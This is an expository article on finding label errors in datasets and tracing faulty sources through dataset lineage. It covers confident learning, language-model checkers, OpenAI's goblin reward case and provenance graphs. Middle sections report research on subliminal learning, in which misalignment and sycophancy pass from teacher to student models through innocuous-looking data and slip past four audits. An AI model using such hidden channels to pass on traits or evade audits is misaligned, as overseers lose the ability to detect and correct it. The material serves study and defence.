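
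| Photograph | Label | P(truck) | P(van) | Probable class | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | truck | 0.90 | 0.10 | truck | +0.80 |
| B | truck | 0.80 | 0.20 | truck | +0.60 |
| C | truck | 0.70 | 0.30 | truck | +0.40 |
| D | truck | 0.20 | 0.80 | van | −0.60 |
| E | van | 0.05 | 0.95 | van | +0.90 |
| F | van | 0.15 | 0.85 | van | +0.70 |
| G | van | 0.40 | 0.60 | none | +0.20 |
| H | van | 0.60 | 0.40 | none | −0.20 |

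Next, the buyer calculates a threshold for each class, which is the average probability of that class among the examples that carry its label:

*t*(truck) = (0.90 + 0.80 + 0.70 + 0.20) / 4 = 0.65

*t*(van) = (0.95 + 0.85 + 0.60 + 0.40) / 4 = 0.70

A photograph probably belongs to a class if its probability for that class reaches the class's threshold. If it reaches more than one threshold, the method picks whichever of those classes has the highest probability. G and H reach neither threshold, so the method leaves them out of the count. Separate thresholds help when a model is overconfident about one class, because that class's threshold rises with its probabilities.

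The buyer then counts the photographs by given label and probable class:

| | Probably truck | Probably van |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled truck | 3 | 1 |
| Labelled van | 0 | 2 |

Four photographs have the label "van", but the second row adds up to only two, so the buyer scales that row up to 0 and 4. The buyer then divides each cell by eight to estimate its share of the data. The only nonzero cell in which label and probable class differ holds 1/8, so the estimated error rate is 12.5%, or one photograph.

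To choose which one, the buyer ranks the photographs by margin, which is the probability of the given label minus the highest probability of any other label. D has the lowest margin, so it goes to a human reviewer. The reviewer doesn't check H, which has the next lowest, because only one error is expected.

Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method finds every error if the predictions are accurate enough and each label is more likely to be given to examples of its own class than to those of any other class. The proof also assumes that errors depend only on an example's true class, not on its content, which is often untrue of vendors' systematic errors.

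### Errors that the checking model learns

Suppose D shows a refrigerated van, and the vendor labelled every refrigerated van in the dataset "truck". Dividing the data into parts doesn't help, because all the parts contain the same mistake. The model learns the mistake and now gives D a 0.90 probability of being a truck. The threshold for trucks rises to 0.825, but D's probability is still above it, and the estimated error rate falls to zero.

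The estimate can also fail when most labels in a slice are correct. For example, when five vendors share the support tickets at random, a model that reproduces the mix of labels gives every Spanish billing ticket a probability of 0.8 for billing and 0.2 for spam. If the model is almost certain about English tickets, both thresholds will be close to 1. The Spanish tickets then reach neither threshold, so the method counts no errors among them. The mislabelled ones still have a margin of −0.6, which puts them near the top of the ranking. A buyer should therefore read the top of the ranking even if the estimated error rate is zero.

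*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) measured how much confident learning misses in practice. RVL-CDIP contains 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against tobacco companies, in 16 categories such as letter, memo and invoice. Seven student volunteers spent about two years checking every label, and the project lead reviewed every case they were unsure about. They found that about 10.5% of the labels were wrong, and that the same mistakes often recurred. Of the pages they moved out of the letter category, 84% were memos.

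Larson and Leach then applied confident learning to the 40,000 test pages, using predictions from eleven models. Of the labels it flagged, 40% to 57% were wrong or doubtful (its precision), and it flagged only 10.5% to 23% of all such labels (its recall). It estimated an error rate of 2% to 6%, whereas the human review had found 11.8%. The most accurate model found the fewest errors, probably because it had best learned the dataset's wrong conventions. Simply flagging every page where the label and prediction differed had higher recall, 24% to 38%, and similar precision.

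For example, nearly 500 pages are placeholders that read "image not available", and most of them are labelled "advertisement". All 45 classifiers that Larson and Leach trained on the original labels predicted "advertisement" for all 54 placeholders in the test set. For 43 of these, the prediction matched the existing label, so there was no reason to suspect an error. For the other 11, the predictions would at best have led someone to replace one wrong label with another.

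RVL-CDIP may be an unusually hard case. Its makers never published definitions of the categories, so Larson and Leach had to write their own, and some of the "errors" are disagreements about whether a page is a letter or a memo. Vendors' annotators usually have written guidelines. But if the guidelines are wrong, the errors will be at least as consistent, and confident learning will have the same difficulty. The method is still useful for deciding which pages to check first. There were 4,719 wrong or doubtful labels, and when the researchers took the same number of the most suspicious pages, 35% to 40% of them had such a label, about three times the rate in a random sample.

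### Comparing vendors and batches

To find errors that a whole batch shares, a buyer needs labels from outside the batch. The buyer could, for example, train the checking model on another vendor's data. If that vendor labelled refrigerated vans correctly, the model should give D a low probability of being a truck, and confident learning can flag it. This fails if both vendors followed the same faulty guidelines or used the same subcontractor. It can also raise false alarms if the vendors' data differ in other ways, for example if only one vendor supplied night photographs. Nobody seems to have published a test of this approach on commercial vendors' data.

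More directly, the buyer can have a second vendor relabel part of the first vendor's batch without seeing the original labels. A random sample of 1,000 support tickets would include about 30 in Spanish, enough to expose the fifth vendor's rule if the buyer breaks the results down by language. Where the labels differ, an expert must decide which vendor is right.

The RVL-CDIP results suggest that relabelling even a modest sample is worth the cost. The same research group had earlier reviewed 16,000 training pages and estimated an error rate of 8.1%, excluding pages with several valid labels. The full review found 9.0%, which was much closer to the sample's estimate than to the one from confident learning.

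The buyer can also use the relabelled examples to compare vendors, or successive batches from one vendor. Suppose experts find 12 errors in 200 labels from one vendor (6%) and 16 in 800 from the others (2%). A standard test of whether the difference could be chance is

*z* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ the numbers of labels checked, and *p* the error rate in all 1,000 labels, 2.8%. Here *z* is about 3.1, and a difference this large would arise by chance only about once in 500 comparisons. A buyer who compares five vendors on 20 slices each makes 100 comparisons, however, and at the usual 5% threshold about five would look suspicious even if all the vendors were equally good. A vendor with harder examples will also look worse than it is, so the comparison is fairest when vendors receive similar examples. A sudden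 rise between two batches from the same vendor may point to new guidelines or a new subcontractor. The result is useful later only if the buyer records it with the batch, as part of its validation status.

### Language models as checkers

In 2022, Chong and colleagues replaced the small models behind the audit's text results with pretrained language models. They fine-tuned a model on a dataset's labels, then ranked held-out examples by −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the existing label. The best version averaged the predictions of three such models. When it flagged as many examples as confident learning had in the audit, its precision was 69% on IMDB, compared with 41% for confident learning, and 66% on Amazon Reviews, compared with 51%. Most of the improvement came from the language models, since adding confident learning to them changed little.

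The advantage almost disappeared when the errors were systematic. Chong and colleagues used tweets in which annotators had labelled each word as a noun, verb or other part of speech. When 5% of the labels came from annotators who had disagreed with the accepted answer, inspecting the most suspicious 5% found 66% of the errors, compared with 36% for confident learning with a weaker model. When the labels were instead the majority votes of crowd workers, about 20% of which contradicted the experts, inspecting the most suspicious 20% found 48% of the errors, compared with 44% for confident learning.

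A language model fine-tuned on those majority votes scored 89.3% on test labels from the same crowd but only 82.0% on the experts' labels. The summary *Working with Label Errors in NLP* (2022) reports that models copy human error patterns once 5% to 15% of the training labels are wrong. A buyer who holds back part of a vendor's batch as a test set may therefore overestimate the model's accuracy.

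Newer language models can judge labels from written instructions, without training on the vendor's data, so they don't learn its mistakes. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) used language models to find label errors in existing datasets and estimated error rates of 6% to 21%. When a model disagreed with a human label and was more than 95% confident, the label was wrong over two-thirds of the time.

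Results vary widely with the information that the checker has. *Adjudicator* (2025) tested several on 1,000 examples, half of them mislabelled:

| Checker | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| One language model | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Several language models together | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| Several models with a knowledge graph | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The knowledge graph, a structured record of how concepts relate to one another, clearly made the biggest difference here. A buyer without a reliable one should expect results closer to those in the first two rows.

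Those precision figures would also be much lower on an ordinary batch, where far fewer than half the labels are wrong. If *e* is the error rate, *s* the checker's recall and α the share of correct labels that it wrongly flags, then

precision = *se* / [*se* + α(1 − *e*)]

The single model's results imply an α of about 0.20, so in a batch with 5% errors, only about 9% of its flags would be real errors. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) makes a similar point about models that check other models' answers. A checker with high overall accuracy may save little human work, because the saving depends on the gap between *s* and α and on the cost of running the checker. The models' stated confidence was poorly calibrated but still helped decide which answers people should check.

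Most of these designs leave the final decision to people. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) uses language models as a first filter for datasets of English sentences translated into formal logic. The models can return "yes", "no" or "unsure", and human reviewers focus on the examples most likely to be wrong.

### Faulty benchmark questions

If many models have already answered the same questions, their results can expose a wrong answer key. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, developed this approach at Stanford University. They start from a standard model of tests:

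P(model *i* answers question *j* correctly) = σ(θᵢ − *z*ⱼ)

Here θᵢ is the model's ability, *z*ⱼ is the question's difficulty and σ converts any number into a probability. A more capable model is more likely to answer any given question correctly, so results on any two questions should be positively correlated. If a question's answer key is wrong, strong models tend to be marked wrong while weak ones sometimes match the key by mistake, and the question's correlation with others can become negative. Truong and colleagues flag the questions with the lowest average correlation.

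They applied this to nine benchmarks, using results from 40 to 91 models for each, and had reviewers inspect the 50 most suspicious questions in each one. In the benchmark where the method did best, 84% of those questions were faulty. The paper gives this figure as the maximum, although Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025) describes it as the precision across all nine. In a Thai examination, text-recognition software had apparently misread the numeral seven as a three, so none of the options was correct. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the grading program rejected "$7.00" because the answer key listed "7".

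The method needs a varied group of models, since models with similar training tend to make the same mistakes. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. A valid question can also look faulty because it tests a different skill from the rest. Invalid questions can affect rankings more than the ten-dataset audit suggests. On GSM8K, where about 5% of the questions were invalid, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-last to second after another team revised the benchmark.

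Truong and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model review the first 100 GSM8K questions, and it identified invalid ones with 98% precision. About 30 of the questions were invalid, but 93.3% of those had grading faults like the one with "$7.00", and only about one had a wrong answer key. The precision figure is therefore weak evidence of how well o1 finds wrong keys.

Agreement among models is much weaker evidence of a labelling error in specialist subjects. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) examined cybersecurity questions on which at least half the models chose the same answer and the answer key gave a different one. GPT-5.4 checked about 1,000 of them against authoritative sources and found the key wrong in 23.8% of cases and right in 65.4%. Human annotators upheld 46 of the 50 decisions they reviewed. A buyer who replaced the key with the majority answer would have introduced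 far more errors than they removed.

### Confidence under a wrong definition

A language model that checks labels also needs the right definition of each one. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, tested this at Caltech with nine language models and five collections of online comments, each with its own definition of toxic, hateful or offensive language. They gave the models either the correct definition or one from a different setting, and asked for a label and a confidence score from 0 to 100.

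With the correct definition, average accuracy was 82.0% and average confidence was 88.1%. With six mismatched definitions, accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 82.6% and confidence from 85.0% to 90.6%. Narrow definitions, which required an attack on a group, lowered the share of comments the models marked as toxic by 7 to 12 percentage points, and the broadest raised it by 13. The models did respond to the definitions, but their confidence did not reveal the mismatch. If a vendor's guidelines define a refrigerated van as a truck, a model that checks the labels against those guidelines may well approve them all with high confidence.

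Adding definitions, examples or automatically improved prompts fixed only 34.8% of the errors that models made when given just the name of the task, and only 20.8% of those made with more than 90% confidence. The nine models date from 2023 to 2025, so newer ones may follow definitions more closely. That would help if the definition is correct, but it would make a faulty one more damaging.

In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (2026), Casanova and colleagues found that a model tends to label more accurately when its own explanation of a concept resembles the intended definition. They recommend checking for this resemblance before large-scale labelling and testing several definitions. A buyer could adapt this by running the checker once with the vendor's guidelines and once with the buyer's own definition, then sending an expert the examples on which the two runs disagree.

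## OpenAI's account of a faulty reward that spread across models

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how one of the company's own reward signals gave higher scores to replies that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The habit appeared in one model after another, though it did little harm. No data vendor was involved, but the case matters because a vendor's scores could go wrong in the same way, and developers rarely explain in public how wrongly scored examples affected their models.

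### Goblins from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to check the model's verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find these increases especially alarming.

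Mentions rose further with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI noticed that they were concentrated among users who had chosen a personality called "Nerdy", in which the model had instructions to be a playful mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. Still, a third of the mentions came from conversations that didn't use Nerdy.

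OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, but it had begun training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause. GPT-5.5 never offered the personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins even more often than GPT-5.4.

### How OpenAI found the cause

OpenAI suspected that training its models to follow personality instructions was the cause, because mentions of goblins and gremlins had grown from release to release. It used its coding tool Codex to compare replies from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other replies to the same task. The task had to be the same because a question about folklore is likely to produce mentions of goblins regardless of the reward.

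The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out in the audit because it tended to give higher scores to replies that mentioned creatures in 76.2% of the datasets. A check of one randomly chosen dataset would have had nearly a one in four chance of missing the bias.

OpenAI doesn't give the size of the bonus, but even a tiny one could have been enough. Suppose a model writes eight equally good replies, and the only one that mentions a goblin gets an extra 0.01. Under GRPO's formula, that reply scores +2.65 and the rest score −0.38. An extra 0.1 would produce the same scores, because GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards. OpenAI does not say whether it used GRPO.

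The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so it did not explain why goblins also appeared in responses without it. During training, OpenAI tracked how often goblins were mentioned with and without the prompt, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. The absolute increases could still have been very different. If both rates tripled, for example, one might go from 3% to 9% and the other from 0.04% to 0.12%.

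OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". The words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" were also verbal tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

### Model outputs reused as training data

OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which the reward favours playful replies, some of which mention goblins, so the model writes more of them. Some of the model's replies then go into fine-tuning data, and training on those makes goblins more likely still. The error began as a score that was too high, but it is now a written answer that looks like any other in the dataset.

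It is unclear how much this loop contributed, because OpenAI does not say how many creature examples it found or report a comparison with a model trained without them. The faulty reward may also have been active during part of GPT-5.5's own training. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* states as fact that a feedback loop spread the habit to other modes, which goes slightly beyond OpenAI's evidence.

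A habit can also spread without reuse of outputs. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (*The Persona Hierarchy Model*, 2026) fine-tuned two small models to mention goblins under one system prompt (the standing instruction that precedes a conversation), then tested them under others. After training under "You are a helpful assistant", Llama-3.1-8B mentioned goblins in 60.1% of replies with that prompt and 50.5% with other prompts. Training under a prompt called Playful Mentor confined the habit much better, with a rate 61.9 percentage points higher under that prompt than under the others. In general, habits spread further when the training prompt left the model's internal activity close to what it was with no system prompt.

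This fits OpenAI's figures, in which most mentions of goblins occurred under Nerdy and some spread beyond it. The comparison is loose because Zhao and colleagues taught the goblin habit through written examples, not a reward.

They also contained the habit by mixing in answers that the original model had written without a system prompt, which cut Llama's goblin mentions under other prompts from 50.5% to 5.4%. Reusing a model's outputs can therefore spread a fault if the model wrote them after acquiring it, or confine the fault if the model wrote them before. A dataset record that gives the model's name but not its version would not show which outputs were used.

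### What each fix could do

Retiring Nerdy removed a prompt but did not change the model. If former Nerdy users then got the same replies as everyone else, mentions of goblins should have fallen by about two-thirds. OpenAI also dropped the faulty reward, which prevents reinforcement in later training but does not change existing models or datasets.

OpenAI's third step was to filter creature words out of the training data. This makes the tic less likely in future models, provided the word list is right. A filter for only goblins and gremlins would have missed the pigeons, and one that included frogs would have removed good examples.

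For GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI resorted to an instruction, quoted by The Decoder, never to talk about goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the instruction appeared twice in the prompt and became public on GitHub before OpenAI had explained it. The instruction works only when it is in the prompt, and OpenAI published a command for starting Codex without it. Removing the habit from the model itself would take further training or a return to an earlier version.

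### Records that might have shortened the search

OpenAI does not describe its dataset records, so readers can only infer what would have sped up its search. It evidently kept training outputs and their scores from each reward, since its comparison needed both. But it found the creature examples in the fine-tuning data by searching for words, so it may have had no quick way to list everything a Nerdy-trained model had written.

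If each fine-tuning example had been stored with the version of the model that wrote it, the system prompt and the rewards used to train that model, OpenAI could have traced the Nerdy reward's effects once it suspected a problem. A single query would have returned every example the reward might have influenced, including those about pigeons. A lineage graph could have extended the query to later datasets and models.

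These records would have been less useful for identifying the reward, because nobody had reason to suspect the Nerdy personality until someone broke down the goblin mentions by personality. OpenAI reports only the overall increases for November. If Nerdy already accounted for most of the mentions then, the same breakdown could have revealed the connection months earlier, perhaps before GPT-5.5's training began.

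### Subliminal learning

A developer can search training data for mentions of goblins, but a model can also pass on a trait through data that shows no sign of it. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) summarises the version published in Nature.

The researchers prompted a teacher model, GPT-4.1, to have a favourite animal or tree, such as the owl, and had it generate only numbers. They then trained a student model on those numbers. When asked, the student mentioned the teacher's favourite more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite. The preference also passed to students through code. A student trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher gave harmful replies, even though the researchers had removed numbers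 with negative associations.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation. Telling a model to love owls shifts its internal activity in a fairly consistent direction:

*v* = average activity with the owl prompt − average activity with a neutral prompt

This shift makes the model talk about owls and slightly changes which digits it picks, in a meaningless way specific to that model. A student with the same internals can predict the teacher's digits better by learning the same shift, and it picks up the preference for owls as a side effect. In a different model, the shift toward owls affects digits differently, so learning it would not help predict the teacher's digits.

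When Blank and colleagues reversed the shift in a trained student, more than half of the behaviour it had acquired disappeared. Their account also helps predict which traits will transfer. For example, adding the direction for raccoons or frogs directly to a Qwen model did not change its favourite animal, and students did not pick up those preferences either.

### When traits transfer

The main condition is that teacher and student were fine-tuned from the same base model. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), which extends the research beyond text, still states this condition. But *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites recent work in which traits passed between different models when the prompts covered a broad range of subjects.

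The training method matters too. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute the effect to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning that keeps the original weights *W*₀ fixed and adds a small correction:

*W* = *W*₀ + (α/*r*)*BA*

*B* and *A* are thin matrices, α is a constant, and the rank *r* limits how complex the correction can be. For a 4,000 × 4,000 weight matrix, rank 8 means training 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million.

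Nief and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves. Before training, Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its replies about favourite animals. This rose to 20.8% after training at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. With full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, subliminal learning disappeared. The rank-32 figure fell to 12.9% when the researchers left out the system prompt used in training. Blank and colleagues likewise found subliminal learning only with low-rank training.

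Large developers can't dismiss the effect on these grounds, however. The strongest and most consistent results came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method OpenAI does not disclose. Traits can also pass through richer training signals than the teacher's text. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) had students write their own replies to harmless prompts while a misaligned teacher supplied only the probability of each word. The students became misaligned, and more so than students that copied the teacher's text. When the researchers changed the data but kept the same teacher, the data affected how much misalignment passed to the students, but the teacher determined which kinds of request showed it most strongly.

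### Hidden preferences in a judge's scores

The goblin fault began with scores, which can also carry hidden preferences. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a neutral model write number sequences. They told a second copy of the model to love a certain animal and, for each prompt, labelled as better the sequence whose probability rose most under that instruction. Training the first model on these labels moved its preferences towards that animal, though only weakly for pandas. In some cases a second round strengthened the effect.

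In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) tested whether numerical rewards in GRPO could pass a judge's preference to a student model. The student wrote invented words or numbers, and a judge with a favourite animal scored them. The student picked up the preference in 17 of 48 settings. The effects were small, with a fairly typical one changing the relative probability of two animals' names by about 7%. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judges were built on a different model.

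The reward in OpenAI's case favoured words that anyone could see, so no hidden channel is needed to explain what happened. But these experiments are still a reason to record both the model that wrote the data and the model that judged it.

### Why the generating model belongs in the record

Deleting every example that shows a fault may not be enough if the remaining examples came from the same model. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, tested this with names of commercial entities. Madl excluded a name from what the student model was trained to predict, but the model's probability of producing it still rose to 0.40 on average, about 2,500 times its earlier level, because related words carried the preference. OpenAI's filter might also have left some tendency towards goblins in the remaining text, though nobody has tested this.

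Testing the finished model can also miss a trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) found that students sometimes develop a preference similar but not identical to the teacher's. Nief and colleagues also saw this in models trained for a wolf preference, which often named the wolverine. In another of Madl's experiments, students acquired about 63% of a teacher's tendency to agree with users' false statements, and four different audits failed to detect it. Madl concludes that for traits of this kind, developers have to rely on the provenance of the training pipeline.

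A useful record for text or scores from a model would therefore give the model's exact version, base model and system prompt. The base model needs its own entry because two products with different names can share one. If the generating model later turns out to have a fault, the developer can find everything it wrote or judged, and first check the student models most likely to have inherited the fault.

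A contractor who secretly pastes chatbot answers into work for an OpenAI project could well be using ChatGPT. The model that wrote the data and the model trained on it might then share a base model, which is when subliminal learning is most reliable. The record would still name a human author. A buyer who cannot establish what wrote a batch should record the generator as "unknown" instead of assuming a person wrote it.

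## Tracing a faulty source through the datasets built from it

In 2019 Gerald Piosenka, a retired engineer, downloaded photographs of children from websites about autism and uploaded them to Kaggle, Google's site for public machine-learning datasets, along with photographs of other children from around the internet. The collection had more than 2,900 faces, half labelled autistic and half not autistic. According to The Transmitter's *Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications that trained neural networks*, researchers then trained networks on it to recognise autism from a child's face.

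Piosenka labelled each picture according to its source, and nobody had confirmed any diagnosis. A child on an autism website might be an autistic child's sibling or a model in a stock photograph. Nobody can now estimate the error rate, because the children are unidentified. As with the COVID-19 X-rays, each label had its own kind of source, so a network could score well by learning what pictures on autism websites look like.

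### Looking for the papers by hand

The publisher Springer Nature noticed the dataset in late 2025 through two papers. Its research integrity team was about to investigate one when Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist, reported the other for "tortured phrases", odd substitutes for standard terms that can indicate machine-written text. Both papers used Piosenka's photographs. *Data Governance Lessons From an Unvalidated Dataset* (Dominy, 2026) credits a single reviewer with noticing the dataset, but The Transmitter's account is more detailed and comes from Springer Nature's head of research integrity.

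The dataset's description mentioned the autism websites it came from, and the psychologist Dorothy Bishop saw the problem as soon as she downloaded the data. So a rough provenance record existed, but the researchers and reviewers behind dozens of papers either didn't read it or didn't mind. Nobody, however, had a list of the dataset's copies and users.

Kaggle had removed the dataset by May 2022 for violating its terms of service. Piosenka then put the files on Google Drive and posted the link in Kaggle comments, and apparent copies from two other users stayed on Kaggle. Those copies disappeared only after The Transmitter contacted Google and Piosenka in 2025. In 2023, Wiley retracted two papers that used the photographs, but as part of an unrelated investigation. It learned of the concerns about the dataset only later.

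Springer Nature searched its own publications and found 38 to retract. The Transmitter searched Google Scholar and found at least 90 publications that cite some version of the dataset. A citation search misses papers that used the photographs without citing them, and it can include papers that only cited them. Medical Brief's *Why dozens of autism publications were retracted* (2026) reports that by March 2026 Springer Nature had nearly finished its retractions, the engineering institute IEEE had attached expressions of concern to 25 articles, and Elsevier and PLOS had also retracted papers. Dozens of other papers were still available without any warning. Retracting a paper also does not affect models trained on the photographs.

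### Lineage as a directed graph

A lineage graph would have made this search much easier. It has a node for each dataset or model, and an arrow from each source to anything made from it. Formally, the graph is *G* = (*V*, *E*), where *V* is the set of nodes, *E* is the set of arrows, and an arrow (*u*, *v*) means *u* contributed to *v*.

Each version needs its own node in the lineage graph. In the goblin case, a model's replies went into the training data of later models, which looks like a loop if all the versions share one node. Separate nodes prevent loops because each version can derive only from what already existed.

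The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, has a common vocabulary for such graphs called PROV. It distinguishes three kinds of node:

- An entity is a thing, such as a dataset version or a trained model.
- An activity is something that happens over a period, such as a labelling project, a merge or a training run.
- An agent is a person, organisation or program with responsibility for an activity or entity.

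PROV also names the links between datasets, the steps that produce them and the people who run those steps. A merged dataset "wasGeneratedBy" a merge, the merge "used" a vendor's batch and "wasAssociatedWith" the engineer who ran it, and the merged dataset "wasDerivedFrom" the batch. Recording the merge as a separate activity is useful because the fault may be in the merge and not in the batch, for example if a script swaps two columns of labels.

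*Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems* (Padovani, Anantharaj and Fiore, 2025) explains that the main purpose of PROV is to let different tools exchange provenance records. The authors' library, yProv4ML, saves the history of training runs in a PROV format. However, a standard format doesn't supply missing facts. If a vendor hides a subcontractor, the provenance graph will be valid PROV but have no node for the people who chose the labels.

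### Searching forward and backward

Suppose the company with the support tickets has three datasets. Batch A is the fifth vendor's delivery of 20,000 tickets, including all 3,000 Spanish ones, which the vendor labelled as spam. Batch B contains the other four vendors' 80,000 tickets, all correctly labelled and none in Spanish. C is a public collection of English tickets. The company merges A with B and A with C, then trains three models. Model 3 is a copy of model 1 trained further on B alone.

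| Item | Made directly from | Everything upstream |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset 1 | A, B | A, B |
| Dataset 2 | A, C | A, C |
| Model 1 | Dataset 1 | Dataset 1, A, B |
| Model 2 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 2, A, C |
| Model 3 | Model 1, B | Model 1, dataset 1, A, B |

If someone discovers that A is faulty, the company searches forward. It lists everything made directly from A (datasets 1 and 2), then everything made from those datasets (models 1 and 2), then everything made from those models (model 3). It stops when a step adds nothing new. The search follows each arrow at most once, so it is fast even on a very large graph. Model 3 would be easy to miss by hand because the data in its latest round of training was clean.

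A backward search starts from a symptom. Suppose nobody suspects A yet, but models 1 and 2 both classify Spanish tickets as spam. The company lists everything upstream of each model and looks for what the two lists share:

{dataset 1, A, B} ∩ {dataset 2, A, C} = {A}

This makes A the main suspect but doesn't prove it is the cause. If the same faulty script had prepared both datasets, the models would behave the same way, and the search would find the script only if the graph includes activities.

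Models that work well can mislead an investigator during a backward search. Suppose C also had 12,000 correctly labelled Spanish tickets. Only 3,000 of the 15,000 Spanish tickets in dataset 2 (20%) would then be wrong, and model 2 would probably sort most Spanish tickets correctly. The investigator might wrongly rule out A and blame B for the fault in model 1, when model 2 works only because C's correct labels outnumber A's wrong ones. A forward search finds every model that the faulty batch could have affected, but someone still has to test which ones it did affect.

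A catalogue can also use the arrows to pass a source's trust level on to whatever people make from it.

### Records by dataset, batch or example

The investigator could have cleared B by breaking down the labels in dataset 1 by language and batch, but only if each row still had its batch number after the merge. The table compares three levels of lineage detail for the 100,000 rows of dataset 1, assuming four bytes for a batch number and, at the finest level, two 32-byte identifiers per row, one for the row and one for its source row.

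| One record for each | What the company can isolate | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | All 100,000 rows together | Two links |
| Batch | The 20,000 rows from A | 0.4 MB |
| Example | Any row and its history, including its annotator if recorded | 6.4 MB per processing step |

Batch numbers are enough in this case because a ticket's language is visible in its text. If the false rule had come from one supervisor in charge of ten annotators, the company would also need a record of who labelled each row to find the affected tickets.

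Lineage records for fine-tuning data take up little storage. For a pretraining collection of 10 billion documents, the finest level of records would take 640 GB per processing step, which is inconvenient but manageable for a large developer. Creating the records is probably a bigger obstacle than storing them. Padovani and colleagues observe that adding provenance tracking takes developers considerable effort, can slow their systems down and often brings no immediate benefit.

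Belhajjame, Mezrioui and Zhao (2025), in *In-Memory Indexing and Querying of Provenance in Data Preparation Pipelines*, show how to keep row-level records compactly. Each processing step gets a grid of zeros and ones, in which

*T*(*o*, *i*) = 1 if output row *o* came from input row *i*

and every other cell is 0. Suppose a filter receives three rows and drops the second. Output row 1 came from input row 1, and output row 2 from input row 3:

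| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Output 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A program searches forward from an input row by reading down its column in the grid, and backward from an output row by reading across. For a longer pipeline, it takes the rows it finds in one grid and looks them up in the next. It can also combine the two searches, going from a bad row in dataset 1 back to the original row in A and then forward to the matching row in dataset 2.

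Nearly all the cells are zero, so the program stores only the positions of the ones. Memory use is proportional to the number of ones multiplied by the number of datasets the step connects. Recording the merge of A and B takes two grids with 100,000 ones in total. Each position is two numbers, so the record is about 200,000 numbers.

A program can fill in the grids after a step runs by comparing the step's inputs with its outputs, or it can attach an identifier to each row beforehand that stays with the row through the step. Belhajjame and colleagues found that comparison was slow for joins on large datasets, so they use identifiers for joins, which combine fields from two tables into one row. For simpler steps such as filters, they compare row numbers, which takes little computation. Their system keeps the grids in memory for people who are still building a pipeline. A company that wants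 to investigate a model two years later would also have to save the grids.

### Content hashes and versions

A content hash is a short string that a program calculates from a piece of data. One common method, SHA-256, always produces 64 characters, however large the file. The same file always gives the same string, but changing a single label in it from "spam" to "billing" gives a completely different one. Two different files are extremely unlikely to share a hash by chance.

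If the company records the hash of batch A on delivery and gets the same hash a year later, it can be confident that the file has not changed. A matching hash, like a digital signature, is no evidence that the labels are right. The same limit applies to Dominy's proposal for preventing another case like the autism photographs. Under that proposal, experts would collect and validate medical data, and a registry would then protect it with a blockchain.

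Hashes are most useful when combined with versions. Suppose the company corrects the Spanish labels in A and overwrites the old file. The lineage graph still links model 1 to "batch A", but anyone who opens the file will find correct labels and conclude that A is not to blame. The company should instead save the correction as version 2, with its own hash, and keep version 1 as the record of what model 1 trained on. Processing scripts need versions as well. Padovani and colleagues propose storing code changes alongside the results of each run, so that a developer can return to the exact script used.

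Reordering a file's rows or merging it with another file changes the hash of the whole file, but not the hashes of individual rows. A website that keeps hashes of the photographs it has removed can recognise exact copies when another user uploads them, but resizing a photograph or saving it again at a different quality changes its hash.

For labelled text, hashing the question and answer together makes a corrected row look like a new one. Hashing them separately is better because when two rows have the same question hash but different answer hashes, either someone has corrected the answer or two sources disagree.

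### Reconstructing lineage from documentation

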